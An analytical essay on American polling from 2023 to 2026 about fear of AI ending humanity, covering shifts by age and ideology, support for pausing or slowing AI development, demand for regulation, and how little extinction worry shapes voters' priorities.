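The total share of adults who were concerned was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, but many young people had stopped worrying and many older people had started. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, the figures were 43% and 44%. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, even in groups of two or three hundred people. Some of the young adults of 2023 had turned 30 by 2026, but far too few to account for a change of this size. The second poll's list of nine threats cannot explain the age gap in 2023, because the first poll had no such list and also showed a strong age effect.

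The share of respondents who thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people fell from 57% in the first poll to 44% in April 2026, while the share who thought it already was rose from 6% to 10%. Fewer people overall thought AI would surpass human intelligence, but about as many as before were concerned that it would end the human race.

General feelings about AI barely changed. In a 2024 YouGov survey, 54% called themselves cautious about AI, 49% concerned and 22% scared. In April 2026 the shares were 54%, 47% and 23%. MarketingProfs reports that 53% were cautious in the late-2024 poll, when concern about extinction was at its lowest. If answers about extinction merely expressed general unease about AI, the two should have risen and fallen together. However, ticking the word "cautious" is a crude measure of unease and could miss a change in how strongly people felt it.

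Early in 2026, YouGov also asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. This figure does not belong in the table. AI is a technology, so logically the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern as the one about AI. The lower figure may be due to chance, or people may again have worried more when the pollster named a specific cause.

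Polls from September 2026 suggest that concern has grown since the spring, but their questions were worded differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Morning Consult had already found 63% concerned in April 2023, when it asked about a similar phrase, "existential threat". The ten-point difference between those two polls is a better guide to the change than the 28-point difference between Quinnipiac's figure and YouGov's from April. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked the result of another September poll to recent warnings from industry figures, so some of the increase may fade once the warnings leave the news.

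### Slowing AI without stopping it

Support for a pause outlasted the news about the letter. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on developing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour and 16% against, compared with 69% and 13% in the first poll.

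Like YouGov in the first poll, Verasight cited only supporters of the pause, in this case "some experts". Its proposal was more demanding in one way, because the pause would have lasted until governments acted, which could take years, instead of ending after six months as YouGov's would have. Respondents may not have thought about that, but the open-ended pause was at least as popular as the short one.

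By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and President Trump was resisting one because of competition with China. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled Americans that month, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a pause, so the 64% doesn't measure support for one. But it suggests that the sentiment behind YouGov's 69% was still common more than three years later.

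In *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, CBS News reported a poll on the same subject and concluded that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also hopeful about some uses, including scientific advances, but pessimism was more common overall.

A wish to slow AI rather than stop it fits Ipsos's April 2023 finding that the public was almost evenly split over a temporary government ban on using AI. It is less clear whether people who want slower development would support a six-month pause, which would stop development of some systems and delay the field as a whole. They could see it as a good way to slow AI or as a step too far.

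Many people who want AI to slow down also want government to act. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share thought it should prioritise protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. Slightly fewer thought the same about competing with China, which is the president's reason for opposing a slowdown.

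### Liberals and conservatives move apart

Liberals were no more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity in 2023, but they were much more worried by September 2026. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance, even if each survey included only 250 of them. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure.

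A gap between liberals and conservatives is often wider than one between Democrats and Republicans, because many Democrats call themselves moderate rather than liberal and some Republicans do not call themselves conservative.

| Date of YouGov poll | Question | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI ending humanity, by ideology | 42% | 45% |
| Early 2026 | A technology ending humanity, by party | 46% | 37% |
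| April 2026 | AI ending humanity, by party | 52% | 48% |
| September 2026 | AI ending humanity, by ideology | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | AI risks "very serious", by party | 53% | 29% |

The four-point party gap of April 2026 could easily be chance. YouGov interviewed 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, and with groups of that size a gap would have to be about ten points to be reliably distinguished from chance. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%, so concern did not rise steadily from right to left. One reason for their lower figure is that 22% were not sure, compared with 12% of Democrats.

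The widest gap in the table comes from a different question, which wasn't limited to extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the share of each party who called the risks of AI very serious. A Democrat could give that answer because of job losses or the power of technology companies. Republicans may agree that there is a risk but choose a milder word for it.

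It is unclear when the split appeared. Liberals may have become more worried between April and September, as the argument over a slowdown reached national politics. Or they may already have been much more worried than other Democrats in the spring, which results reported only by party would not show. Polls that reported results by both party and ideology each time would distinguish between these explanations.

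One explanation for the agreement between the parties in 2023 was that no politician had yet told voters which side to take. If so, voters would split once leaders disagreed, and they have since split. But conservatives did not become less concerned when a Republican president opposed a slowdown, as they should have if voters had simply followed their leaders. More than two in five conservatives were still concerned. Distrust of the president may have made liberals more concerned, but so may warnings from AI companies, and the polls can't separate these causes.

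Despite disagreement about the danger, neither party yet had a clear advantage on AI. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In the autumn, Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans saw an advantage for either party, and that Democrats and Republicans both worried about the speed of development. The president's rating on AI was worse than his party's result in the spring might suggest, with 67% disapproving of how he was handling it.

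### How highly voters rank AI

The best evidence on whether fear of extinction affects votes comes from a poll Jain described for the magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. One in four voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% did both.

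That means roughly one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority. Among everyone else, it was about one in eighteen (4% out of 73%). Since these calculations use rounded percentages, the true rate among those expecting extinction could be as high as one in nine. Even so, voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were little more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

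This supports the forum member who argued in 2023 that such answers do not guide votes. It is stronger evidence than the original poll offered, because calling extinction likely goes further than being somewhat concerned about it. Voters who rank AI highly seem mostly to have other reasons, and worry about jobs is an obvious possibility. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. A YouGov poll in May, reported by CBS News (2026), also found that most Americans, both younger and older, expected fewer jobs.

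Extinction also came last among people's worries about AI itself. YouGov asked about 15 other possible effects on the same scale, and at least 65% were concerned about each of them, compared with 45% for the end of the human race. While 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, only 18% were very concerned about extinction. Fewer people were worried about their own work than about extinction, with 36% of employed people concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. The two answers probably express different kinds of fear, with people thinking about the world in general when asked about extinction and about their own finances when asked about work.

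A place in the top two is a demanding test, though, because a lower-ranked issue can still decide someone's vote when they like two candidates equally. And if neither party seems better on AI, even a voter who sincerely fears extinction has little reason to choose between them on that issue. A pollster could measure the effect on votes directly by showing people pairs of imaginary candidates, varying the candidates' positions on AI at random and seeing whether people's choices change.

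The poll also came before the September debate about a slowdown and the rise in concern among liberals, so AI may have become a higher priority for voters since. Ortutay and Sanders noted that the data centres behind AI had become prominent in major races before the November midterm elections. But a voter can oppose a data centre because of its effect on the neighbourhood, without having a view on whether AI will end humanity.

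The Argument suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and its poll provides slight support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common. People can see AI take over work in other industries before it reaches their own, but they can't see extinction happen elsewhere first. If voters come to rank that danger higher, the reason will probably be an accident short of extinction, or warnings from people they trust.
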